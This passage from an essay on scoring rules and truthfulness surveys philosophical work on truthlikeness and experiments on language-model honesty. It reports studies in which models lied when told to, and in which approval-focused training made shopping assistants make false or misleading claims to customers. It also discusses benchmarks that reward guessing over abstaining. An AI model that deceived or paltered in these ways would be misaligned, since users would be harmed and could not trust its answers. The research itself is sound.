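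3. On "hot" and "rainy", the certain speaker is right once and wrong once, and pays 1 in total. The divided speaker has a credence of 0.5 in both statements and pays less than 1.
4. The same is true of every other pair of statements that turn into each other when heat and rain trade places. The two speakers pay the same for all remaining statements. Proximity can therefore hold only if every such pair has a weight of 0.
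5. Since equivalent statements get equal weights, only "hot if and only if rainy" and its negation can still count. The speaker who is certain of "hot and dry" is completely wrong about both. Someone who moves half of that credence to "cold and dry", which is further from the truth, is only half wrong about them and gets a better score. This breaks Proximity.

Oddie also considers weights that change with the facts, so that statements closer to the truth count for more. "Hot" would then have to outweigh "cold", but step 4 gives both a weight of 0. (This version needs a slightly stronger principle, on which replacing a possible answer with a closer one always counts as an improvement.)

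The conflict appears in the plain Brier score with all 15 statements weighted equally. Certainty in "hot and dry" receives a penalty of 0.53, while dividing one's credence equally among the three false states receives a penalty of only 0.35.

Giving up one of the assumptions doesn't obviously help. Dropping the upper limit allows logarithmic penalties, but these are generally infinite both for certainty in "hot and dry" and for certainty in "cold and dry". Oddie thinks the equal treatment of truths and falsehoods is beyond dispute, since being 70% confident of rain is the same as being 30% confident of no rain. He leaves open whether a score that is not a weighted sum could work, but calls the prospects "far from promising". Step 1 of the proof doesn't apply to absolute error, because the penalty for a credence of 0.5 is exactly 0.5, but absolute error rewards exaggeration. The remaining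 option is to give up Proximity itself.

### A proper score that is sensitive to distance

Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, replies that Proximity is too strong. Suppose there are three planets, but there could have been anywhere from one to five. One person is certain that there are four, and another is evenly divided between two and four. Both have placed all their credence one planet away from the truth, so under Proximity the divided person can't score better. Schoenfield thinks this assumes that only the amount of credence in the truth and the closeness of the rest matter. How evenly a person spreads credence over falsehoods might matter too.

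She proposes instead to apply the Brier score to the statements "there is at most one planet", "there are at most two planets" and so on, and add up the results. Forecasters call this the *ranked probability score*. It is strictly proper because each squared error is strictly proper and the credences in the "at most" statements determine the credence in every exact number.

The person who is certain of four is wrong only about "at most three", which is true but which they give a credence of 0, so they score 1. The divided person has a credence of 0.5 in each of "at most two" and "at most three", and scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

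| Stated credences (the truth is 3) | Plain Brier score | Ranked probability score | Average distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all on 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all on 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| all on 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| half on 2, half on 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| half on 1, half on 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| a fifth on each number | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The penalty for being certain of a wrong number equals that number's distance from the truth. There are 8 planets, so certainty that there are 9 gets a penalty of 1, and certainty that there are 9 billion gets a penalty of almost 9 billion. A proper score can therefore penalize a small error less than a large one, even though it violates Proximity.

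The last column shows the ranked probability score computed with absolute errors instead of squared ones. Schoenfield proves that, of two people who give the truth the same credence, this version always favours the one whose credence lies closer to it, but the version is improper. She imagines someone whose evidence supports a credence of 0.9 in eight planets and 0.1 in one planet, and who considers moving the 0.1 to seven planets because eight is probably right and seven is closer to it. The move would be dishonest, since the evidence has ruled out seven. It would improve the person's expected score from 1.26 to 0.78 with absolute errors, but worsen it from 0.63 to 0.69 with squared errors.

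### Whether a score should reward spreading

The ranked probability score can get worse when credence moves towards the truth. Suppose again that there are three planets, and someone has a credence of 0.9 in one planet and 0.1 in five, which gives a score of 1.64. If the 0.1 moves from five to two, which is closer, the score worsens to 1.81, because all the credence is now on numbers that are too low. Schoenfield accepts cases like this. She proves that moving credence closer to the truth always improves the score if the credence in the truth itself stays the same and the person spreads credence at least as evenly as before over the false statements that count.

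Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also rejects Proximity. Suppose the evening will be rainy and windy. A forecaster who had divided her credence equally among the three false alternatives becomes certain that it will be rainy and still. Dunn says she has overcommitted to one falsehood. He compares her earlier state to withholding judgement among three wrong hypotheses, which seems a smaller mistake than firmly believing one of them.

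Schoenfield adds a practical argument, based on a result by the statistician Mark Schervish. Suppose a person will buy any bet that costs less than they think it is worth, and we don't know what prices they will face. If they have a credence of *x* in a falsehood, they will buy any bet on it priced below *x* and lose what they paid. If all prices between 0 and 1 are equally likely, their average loss is *x*²/2. A person with a credence of 1 in one falsehood therefore loses 0.5 on average, while a person with credences of 0.5 in two different falsehoods loses 0.25 in total.

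This seems a good defence of the verdict on the two people who are each one planet out. A listener who hears "two or four, equally likely" knows not to rely on four, unlike one who hears "certainly four". But the table also shows an even split between one and five, the two worst answers, tying with certainty in four. That result is harder to defend, because a host who has to put out chairs for three guests would be better off with the confident "four", which leaves one chair too many, than with "one or five". Rewarding spread is worth accepting for the sake of honest reports when listeners will use the credences in many different decisions, but not when they only need a number that is roughly right.

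### Which statements should count

The ranked probability score rewards closeness because the number of "at most" statements that separate two answers matches the distance between them. Other natural choices of statements don't have this property. If the possible answers are one to four and the evaluator scores every unbroken range equally, such as "two or three" and "between two and four", then certainty in three and certainty in four get the same score when the truth is one. Numbers in the middle belong to more ranges than numbers at the ends, so certainty in three commits the speaker to more false ranges, which offsets its being closer to the truth.

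The right choice also depends on the question. Someone planning how many chairs to put out for a party wants a guess of 14 to count as nearly right when 15 people come. Someone planning a game for pairs may care more about whether the number is odd, in which case 13 is a better guess than 14. Dunn thinks that the interests of the speaker or the evaluator should fix the weights. In another of his examples, a forecaster has a credence of 0.1 in the truth, "rainy and windy", and 0.3 in each of the three alternatives. She then rules out "dry and still" and raises her other credences in proportion. Her credences in rain and in wind each rise from 0.4 to 0.57, but her credence in "rainy if and only if windy", which is also true, falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Whether she has become more accurate depends on which statements count. This is a new form of Miller's objection about the choice of traits, and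 the most practical answer again seems to be to ask what the question is for.

Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, takes this flexibility further by proposing that the evaluator choose the weights once the truth is known. He doubts that any single formula can handle all the relevant cases. For example, if a house contains 90 legs and everyone in it has two, then 94 is arguably a better guess than 91, although it is further away. He would also score only mutually exclusive answers, which excludes "hot", "rainy" and the other overlapping statements that Oddie's proof relies on.

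The proposal blocks that proof, but it has two defects. For the four kinds of weather, Mărginean gives weight only to the true answer and the one furthest from it. Certainty in "hot and dry" therefore scores the same as an even split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", although he wanted certainty to score better.

More seriously, the score is improper. Suppose a speaker has credences of 0.6 in "hot and rainy" and 0.2 each in "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy". If the true answer and the furthest one each have a weight of 1, an honest report has an expected score of 0.368. Exaggerating the favourite to 0.75 and giving the other two 0.125 each improves this to 0.35, since lower is better. Oddie had warned that a score may not be proper if its weights depend on the truth. Such weights may still be useful for judging past forecasts, but speakers who know about them in advance have a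 reason to misreport their credences.

### When ruling out a falsehood makes the score worse

Don Fallis and Peter Lewis object to the Brier score for a reason unrelated to distance. The score can worsen when someone rules out a falsehood and becomes more confident of the truth. In their example, Tom committed a murder, but a detective assigns a credence of only 1/7 to his guilt and 3/7 each to Dick's and Harry's. The detective then learns only that Harry is innocent, so the credences become 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick, and the Brier score worsens from 1.10 to 1.13.

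Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, argue that this happens often in science. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 ruled out a stationary ether, the supposed medium for light, but most physicists still believed in an ether of some kind. If a physicist began with credences of 0.04 in no ether, 0.48 in an ether that the earth drags along and 0.48 in a stationary one, their Brier score rose from 1.38 to 1.69, though most people would call the result progress.

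Dunn replies that concentrating credence on one falsehood does make a person less accurate. Lewis and Fallis accept that this concentration may matter to accuracy, but deny that it should outweigh both eliminating a falsehood and becoming more confident in the truth.

Counting closeness removes some of these cases. In the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis found that washing hands prevented childbed fever and blamed particles from corpses. He was wrong about the particles but right that hands carried the disease. If the evaluator scores only whether hands carry it and whether microbes cause it, the score improves from 3.26 to 1.96. The same method doesn't help with Léon Foucault's experiment of 1850, which ruled out Newton's particles of light in favour of waves. Each theory was half right, so moving credence from one to the other doesn't bring it closer to the truth, and the score still worsens from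 1.31 to 1.90.

The objection matters less for honesty than for measuring progress. As Lewis and colleagues accept, a detective judged by the Brier score still expects to score best by updating on the evidence about Harry and reporting the resulting credences. But someone who compares an AI system's scores before and after an update could conclude that it had got worse when it had only ruled out a wrong answer. The simple logarithmic score avoids this problem because it depends only on the credence in the true answer, but for the same reason it can't give credit for near misses.

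### From credences to an answer

Under any strictly proper score, speakers expect to do best by reporting their actual credences, but these scores can rank two honest speakers differently. For example, if one speaker has a credence of 0.5 that there are 8 planets and 0.5 that there is 1, and another has 0.4 in 8 and 0.3 each in 7 and 9, the plain Brier score slightly favours the first, 0.50 to 0.54 (lower is better). The logarithmic score also favours the first, 0.69 to 0.92, but the ranked probability score strongly favours the second, 0.18 to 1.75. An evaluator who selects AI systems by score therefore has to decide how much near misses matter.

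The philosophical literature doesn't settle which score to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes some arguments that single out the Brier score and another that allows a family of strictly proper scores. A more promising approach is to start with the decisions that people will base on the credences. Levinstein explains that, under natural assumptions, averaging the losses from those decisions produces a proper score. If users mostly ask how many chairs to put out, the ranked probability score is a natural choice. But if they ask which of three people committed a murder, it may be that neither wrong answer is closer to the truth than the other.

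Stating credences also changes what a listener can criticize a speaker for. If a system says it is 70% confident of rain and the day stays dry, it has said nothing false. The listener can fairly complain only if the system didn't have that confidence or shouldn't have had it. Checking this usually takes a long record of similar statements, which someone who asks one question doesn't have.

Many listeners also want a single answer, and a proper score doesn't supply one. Suppose a host asks how many guests to expect, and the speaker's credences are 0.4 in four, 0.3 in eight and 0.3 in nine. Four is the most probable number, eight has the smallest expected distance from the truth, and 6.7 has the smallest expected squared distance. The speaker still needs a rule for choosing among them, and choosing that rule raises the same disputes about closeness and information.

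One compromise is to name a single answer and say how likely it is to be right, as in "8 planets, and I'm 60% sure". The Brier score rewards stating the 60% honestly, but it doesn't reward choosing a good answer. A system that replied "9 billion planets, and I'm 0% sure" would get a perfect score. The evaluator therefore has to reward the answer as well as the stated confidence, and decide whether 9 deserves any credit when the truth is 8.

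## Rounded, simplified and useful falsehoods

Some slightly inaccurate statements seem to deserve full credit. If someone asks the time at 11:58, many people would answer "It's noon," and few would complain about the two-minute error. A guide who says a town of 49,812 people has a population of 50,000 also seems to have done nothing wrong.

Theories of truthlikeness partly explain why a rounded answer can be acceptable even when it is false. If the time is 11:58, "between 11:50 and 12:10" is true, but the times it allows are on average about 5.4 minutes off, while the false "noon" is only two minutes off. The size of the error can't be the whole explanation, though. Two minutes hardly matter to someone wondering about lunch, but someone whose train leaves at 11:59 may hear "noon" and give up on a train they could still have caught.

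### Three readings of "it's noon"

On one reading, the speaker has said something true, because "noon" in ordinary talk covers some minutes on either side, and the context determines how many. So at 11:58 the statement is true for the person thinking about lunch but false for the person catching a train.

On a second reading, the statement is false but this does not matter. *Truthfulness and Relevance* (Wilson and Sperber, 2002) argues that hearers expect relevance, rather than literal truth, from both literal and loose talk. In their theory, an utterance is more relevant the more true consequences the hearer can draw from it, and the less effort this takes. *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber) argues that only the conclusions the hearer is entitled to draw have to be true. Someone who hears "I will be ready in a second" concludes that the speaker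 will be ready soon, and ignores the false consequence that it will take less than two seconds.

The remaining possibility is that the speaker has broken a rule of truthfulness, but too slightly for anyone to mind. Van der Henst and colleagues note that philosophers who believe in this rule, including Grice and David Lewis, don't claim that people must always follow it strictly. They add that, on this view, rounding is at best a tolerable weakness.

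The first reading suits round numbers, because hearers know that people use them for approximate amounts. It suits "in a second" less well, since the phrase would have to cover several minutes. Simplified teaching is harder to fit to either of the first two readings. A teacher who tells young children that you can't take 7 from 5 is not speaking loosely, and the children won't hear it that way. They will rightly conclude that they can't take 7 apples from a pile of 5, but wrongly conclude that 5 − 7 has no answer. It seems most accurate to say that the teacher has told them something false, perhaps for a good reason.

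### Asking strangers for the time

In 2002, Van der Henst and colleagues reported three experiments in which they asked people in public places in France for the time. If nobody rounded, about 20% of the answers would still fall on a multiple of five minutes. The researchers estimated the share of people who round by subtracting this 20% from the observed share of such answers and dividing the result by 80%.

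They first approached male science students at a Paris university, because digital watches were popular in that group. An estimated 97% of those with analogue watches rounded. These students may just have been saving themselves the effort of reading an analogue watch to the minute. But 57% of those with digital watches rounded too, although they could have read out the display.

People might also round because they don't trust their watches. The second experiment, in a shopping centre in Lille, included only people with analogue watches. When the experimenter only asked for the time, 94% rounded. When he held up a watch and said it was going wrong, 49% did. In the third experiment, in the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris, the experimenters mentioned an appointment. Of the people who gave a time 16 to 30 minutes before the appointment, 97% rounded, compared with 75% of those who gave a time less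 than 15 minutes before it. Each experiment produced between 86 and 99 usable answers.

Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more to speakers than strict truthfulness. Their results show that people adjust their precision to what the hearer needs, sometimes with extra effort. But we would expect the same pattern if "3:10" can be true when read loosely. On that reading, "3:10" is no longer a true answer at 3:08 when the hearer is setting a watch and needs the exact minute, so a truthful speaker has to be more precise. The experiments count against the idea that speakers aim at accuracy to the minute, but leave the first two readings about equally well supported.

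### Choosing between true and useful messages

A sharper test needs a false statement that the hearer will take at face value. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues) presents a game designed for this purpose. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments with people that used such a game.

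Each participant played a guide whose tourists had to pick one mushroom from a patch of three. A mushroom's value was the sum of the values of its colour and its pattern. For example, green was worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots were worth +1, a plain surface 0 and stripes −1. The tourists knew none of this, and the guide could tell them a value for one feature. If the best mushroom in the patch is red with spots and none is green, "Spots are +1" is true and useful, "Green is +2" is true but useless, and "Spots are +2" is false but useful.

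Sumers and colleagues modelled the guide as maximizing a weighted score:

λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truthfulness

Truthfulness is +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. Usefulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist will pick after hearing the message. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two, from only truthfulness at λ = 0 to only usefulness at λ = 1.

Exaggeration can be useful when it makes a hesitant listener more decisive. Suppose the patch contains a red spotted mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. The tourist assumes that any feature the guide doesn't mention is worth 0. Suppose also that the chance of picking a mushroom is proportional to *e* raised to the value the tourist expects, so the tourist usually, but not always, picks the one that sounds best. After "Spots are +1", the tourist picks the spotted mushroom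 58% of the time and gets −0.06 on average. After the exaggeration "Spots are +2", the tourist picks it 79% of the time and gets 0.47 on average. In this patch, a guide should prefer the exaggeration to the true message only if λ is above about 0.79.

Sumers and colleagues found that people cared about both truth and usefulness, and made a graded trade-off when the two conflicted. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, the documentation for a computer version of their model, gives the best-fitting values of λ, the weight on usefulness relative to truth. Without special instructions, λ was 0.55 when participants could choose any of 30 messages and 0.75 when they decided whether to endorse a given message. Pushing participants towards truth lowered λ to 0.35 and 0.15 respectively, and pushing them towards usefulness raised it to 0.85 and 0.90.

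So people do not treat truth as an absolute requirement, at least in a game. But the game's score counts only one choice, so it misses the harm a useful falsehood can do later. Suppose the tourist later learns that green is worth +2 and has to choose between a plain green mushroom and a red spotted one. The green one is worth twice as much, but a tourist who still believes that spots are worth +2 will think the two are equally good. The earlier paper by Sumers and colleagues makes the related point that speakers who consider more of the listener's possible choices have more reason to be truthful. A chatbot usually doesn't know what else a user will do with an answer, so it has a strong reason to leave the user with accurate beliefs.

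### Language models as guides

In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024) gave the guide's job to seven language models. They studied the effects of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards the answers people prefer, and of asking a model to reason before it answers. In the first experiment, the models could choose any of the 30 messages. For five of the models, the table gives the share of messages that were true and the share that were useful.

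| Model | True, answering directly | Useful, answering directly | True, after reasoning | Useful, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, before RLHF | 63% | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| Mixtral, after RLHF | 91% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Llama 2, before RLHF | 41% | 51% | 56% | 87% |
| Llama 2, after RLHF | 59% | 74% | 57% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 91% |

When the models answered directly, RLHF improved both truth and usefulness. Reasoning usually made messages more useful, but it made the trained Mixtral model much less truthful, and the share of its false messages that were useful rose from 48% to 81%. GPT-4's results show that this loss of truthfulness was unnecessary, since a guide could nearly always find a message that was both true and useful.

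Liu and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from honesty towards helpfulness, but one of their examples suggests a simpler explanation for some of it. The trained Mixtral model correctly calculated that a green spotted mushroom was worth +1 in total, then told the tourist, "Green is worth +1", although green was worth −1. The model didn't weigh lying against telling the truth in its written reasoning. It may just have confused the value of the mushroom with the value of its colour.

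The second experiment forced a choice between saying a given message and staying silent. With neutral instructions and time to reason, 94% of the messages that GPT-4 Turbo chose to say were true. When it was told that only tasty mushrooms mattered and that it was allowed to lie, the share fell to 44% and the fitted λ rose from 0.06 to 0.75, the value Linglib lists for people with no special instructions. Liu and colleagues then replaced the mushrooms with houses in a new town, and similar instructions lowered the share of true messages from 83% to 47%. These models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but they show that a sentence of instruction can greatly change how much truth affects a model's choices.

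### True statements that mislead

True statements can also do harm in the same game. If the only spotted mushroom in a patch is blue, it is worth −1, but the true statement "Spots are +1" steers the tourist towards it. Outside the game, speakers can deliberately mislead people with true statements, which researchers call *paltering*. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues) gives the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

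Selective reporting can mislead even when every reported result is genuine. Suppose a good product passes a test 80% of the time and a mediocre one 50% of the time, and a buyer thinks the two kinds equally likely. If the seller ran one test and reports a pass, the buyer should become about 62% confident that the product is good. If the seller ran ten tests and would report any pass, the same true report should leave the buyer at about 50%, because almost every product would pass at least one of the ten. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied senders who choose which pieces of verifiable evidence to disclose, and their experiment confirmed the main qualitative predictions of a theory of such selection.

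*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on human approval makes language models more misleading. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for truth. In one set of tests, a model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or neither. They compared models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction.

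Before this training, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where the information it had showed otherwise, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. Afterwards the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had become less closely tied to those beliefs, so it doesn't seem to have become confused about the facts. They measure this with a Bullshit Index, which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between a model's credence in a statement and whether it asserts the statement. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would score close to 0, because the index measures indifference to the truth. After the training, the index rose by 0.285.

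*Paltering*, misleading people with literally true statements, also became more common, rising by 57.8% in the shopping tests. Unsupported claims rose by 55.6% and *weasel words*, vague phrases such as "many experts say", by 26.8%. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the increases were only about 8% to 10%.

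Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each habit harmed the customers' purchases. Before training, paltering (misleading with selective truths) and unsupported claims did similar harm. After training, the estimated harm from paltering had grown from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale of customer benefit, exceeding the 0.53 for unsupported claims. Weasel words no longer had a significant effect.

The labels in this study are less reliable than the figures on false claims. Another language model assigned them. It matched the majority of human judges in 70% to 90% of cases, but the judges hardly agreed with one another. Weasel words are especially hard to judge. One example, "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", is evasive if the seller knows more, but exactly right if the evidence is weak.

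This study and that of Liu and colleagues tested different things, although their findings on RLHF seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues found that general training on human preferences made two models more truthful in a game where the models had nothing to gain by pleasing anyone. This study found that training for immediate satisfaction made models less truthful in a shop where good news pleased the customer. Liu and colleagues also scored honesty by the literal truth of each message, so their score could not have detected paltering.

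### Careless speech

Rounding and simplification can do harm even when the speaker has no wish to please or persuade. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) use the term *careless speech* for text that lacks appropriate care for truth. The text must answer a prompt that calls for facts, and an average user must reasonably take it as factual. It must also have at least one of several faults, such as factual errors, reliance on a single school of thought, missing signs of uncertainty, or missing or inaccurate references. The faults also include incompleteness, so an answer can be careless even if every sentence in it is correct, because it lacks context that the reader needs to interpret it.

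Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell consider confidently stated subtle inaccuracies and oversimplifications more dangerous than obvious inventions, because even experts may believe them. They also argue that much of the harm is cumulative. Language models tend to repeat the most common account of a subject, people publish the results, and later models train on them, so minority views and complications gradually disappear from what people read. Their proposed remedy is a legal duty on model providers to reduce careless speech, partly by drawing on more varied and representative sources.

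According to the cumulative argument, which the experiments don't address, a simplification may serve each person who hears it and still do harm if a few systems give it to millions of people. Schools partly guard against this, since a child who is told that you can't subtract a larger number from a smaller one usually learns about negative numbers from a later teacher. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question may never get the correction.

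But the definition is too broad to serve as a rule for single answers. Every answer leaves something out, and a system that included all the context anyone might need would make its main point hard to find. Wachter and colleagues sensibly limit the fault to omitting "vital" context, but what is vital depends on the reader's purpose. They accept that observers can justifiably disagree about whether a given answer is careless. The concept is therefore more useful for judging a company's general practices than for grading individual answers.

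### Rules that companies have written

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models both cover misleading truths as well as lies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that by default the assistant should not mislead users, whether by intentionally stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. This explicitly includes white lies, as well as false impressions deliberately created with technically true statements or selective framing.

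Both rules seem to allow "It's noon" at 11:58, since the speaker isn't trying to give anyone a false impression. They also seem to forbid telling a shopper only about the one test a product passed. Simplifications are harder to judge. An adult who asks how vaccines work doesn't need every exception, but leaving out one that applies to them could materially change what they understand. A rule against deliberate deception also does little about careless speech, where nobody intends the false impression.

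These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Model Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, a post about tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. Such tests are necessary because training for approval can work against a written rule, as the shopping experiment shows.

### The sentence or the hearer's belief

An evaluator could measure closeness to the truth on the sentence itself, or on what the hearer comes to believe. Scoring the sentence is simpler, but it misses selective truths, and the score is easy to inflate. In an example from Romero, a laboratory report gives an electrical resistance as 10 ohms when the measured value is 100, which earns a score of 0.1. The report also contains correct measurements of marks on the device that holds the specimen, each worth 1. With nine of these, the ten claims average 0.91, although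 a reader who wanted the resistance has learned a badly wrong figure.

Measuring the listener's beliefs gives better verdicts. Someone who hears "noon" and concludes that it is about lunchtime believes something true. The buyer who hears about the one successful test becomes more confident that the product is good, going from 50% to 62%. If the product is in fact mediocre, the Brier penalty on that belief rises from 0.25 to 0.38, even though the seller's sentence was true.

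A standard based on beliefs is also stricter than one based on usefulness. "Spots are +2" leads the tourist to a good mushroom but gives them a false belief, so it scores lower. A white lie about a friend's cooking also scores lower, however kind it is. This seems right for an AI system that can't foresee how else people will use its answers.

People can interpret the same statement differently, though, and a speaker isn't to blame for every misunderstanding. An answer should therefore be judged by what a reasonable person who asked that question would come to believe, a standard much like the average user in the definition of careless speech. An evaluator could estimate this by having people read an answer and then asking them questions about the subject, including some that the answer avoided. This takes more work than checking sentences, and the readers need to resemble the people who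 will use the system.

The literal truth of a sentence matters as well as the beliefs it produces. Suppose users learn that a system exaggerates and start to halve every figure it gives. The system could then produce accurate beliefs by doubling every figure, but it would badly mislead anyone who didn't know about the habit. People also copy answers into places where nobody knows the original context, so a rounded time that was fine in conversation may end up in an accident report. A plain falsehood should therefore count as a fault of its own unless a reasonable hearer would recognise it as approximate. The speaker can usually avoid the falsehood with a small change in wording. "About noon" is true at 11:58 and adds only one word, and a teacher can say, "You can't take 7 from 5 with the numbers we've learned so far."

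## Tests that score right answers, wrong answers and silence

Most tests of language models grade answers instead of stated credences. Such a test needs a mark for "I don't know" as well as for right and wrong answers, and the choice of marks determines when guessing improves a model's score.

### TruthfulQA and "No comment"

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. They cover 38 categories, including health and law. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3's answer to a question about cracking your knuckles was that it may cause arthritis. Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and kept the 437 it did not consistently get right. They then wrote another 380 without testing them.

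Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" and "I don't know" therefore counted as truthful, even if the model in some sense knew the answer, because nobody could reliably check what it knew. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would have been perfectly truthful by this standard, so they also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question.

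| | True | True and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (GPT-3, with a prompt encouraging truthful answers) | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

About 37% of the model's answers were true but uninformative, compared with 7% of the person's. Changing GPT-3's prompt significantly affected how often it was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative. The prompts that made it more truthful seem mainly to have replaced false answers with uninformative ones. The human figures are only a rough guide to what was achievable, because they come from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with access to the internet.

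Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family, but more informative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered, "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. On truth alone, the smallest version's answer would have scored higher.

These results are now mostly of historical interest. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may do well because they were in its training data. The factuality section of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists two newer tests, the HHEM leaderboard and AA-Omniscience.

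TruthfulQA's two measures don't specify how much truth is worth giving up for information. One way to combine them is to count only answers that are both true and informative. But "No comment" then scores zero, the same as a falsehood, so a model that doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Most leading tests have this flaw, according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood and explain it in two steps. The first is initial training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

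The second step of the argument is that later training doesn't fully solve the problem, even though it could teach the model to say "I don't know". Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a credence of *p* in its best answer, its expected score is *p* for giving that answer and 0 for abstaining, so even a random guess at a birthday has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure, and developers who select models by such scores will tend to choose the one that guesses.

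*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten influential tests. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies out of 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The company's newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. Subtracting even a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

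OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that however much models know and however well they search, their accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable. It adds that a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

The argument shows that these tests reward guessing. How much of actual models' guessing results from the tests is less clear, since developers also have users to satisfy. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini is evidence that developers don't always follow the incentive, because the model declined to answer 63% of these questions and scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

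### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that many school exams already use, which is to subtract points for errors. Choose a confidence threshold *t* between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering is then worthwhile only when the model's credence *p* is above *t*:

1. The expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).
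2. This is positive if *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*.
3. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. The speaker who is 60% confident that there are 8 planets should answer at a threshold of 0.5, because the expected score for saying "8" is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At 0.75 the speaker should abstain, because the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

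A test can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to understand because, if abstaining earns 75% credit, it obviously makes sense to guess only when more than 75% sure.

This score is an epistemic utility, like Levi's, but much simpler. It has only two grades of answer, right and wrong, so "9 planets" and "9 billion planets" get the same penalty. Unlike Levi's, it also has no penalty for each possibility that an answer leaves open. The speaker is 95% confident that there are between 7 and 9 planets, but the score doesn't specify whether this range should count as right, wrong or an abstention.

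### Putting the penalty in the question

The threshold reflects how bad an error is compared with no answer, so no single value is always correct. An invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest stating in each test question how errors and abstentions will affect the score, which they call an "open rubric". One model can then do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains may do best at one threshold and a model that rarely abstains at another.

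The idea was tested on four models with a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers a question twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. In the table, accuracy is the share of right answers, and the net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer. Each cell gives the result without the check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Net score, no penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated |
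|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
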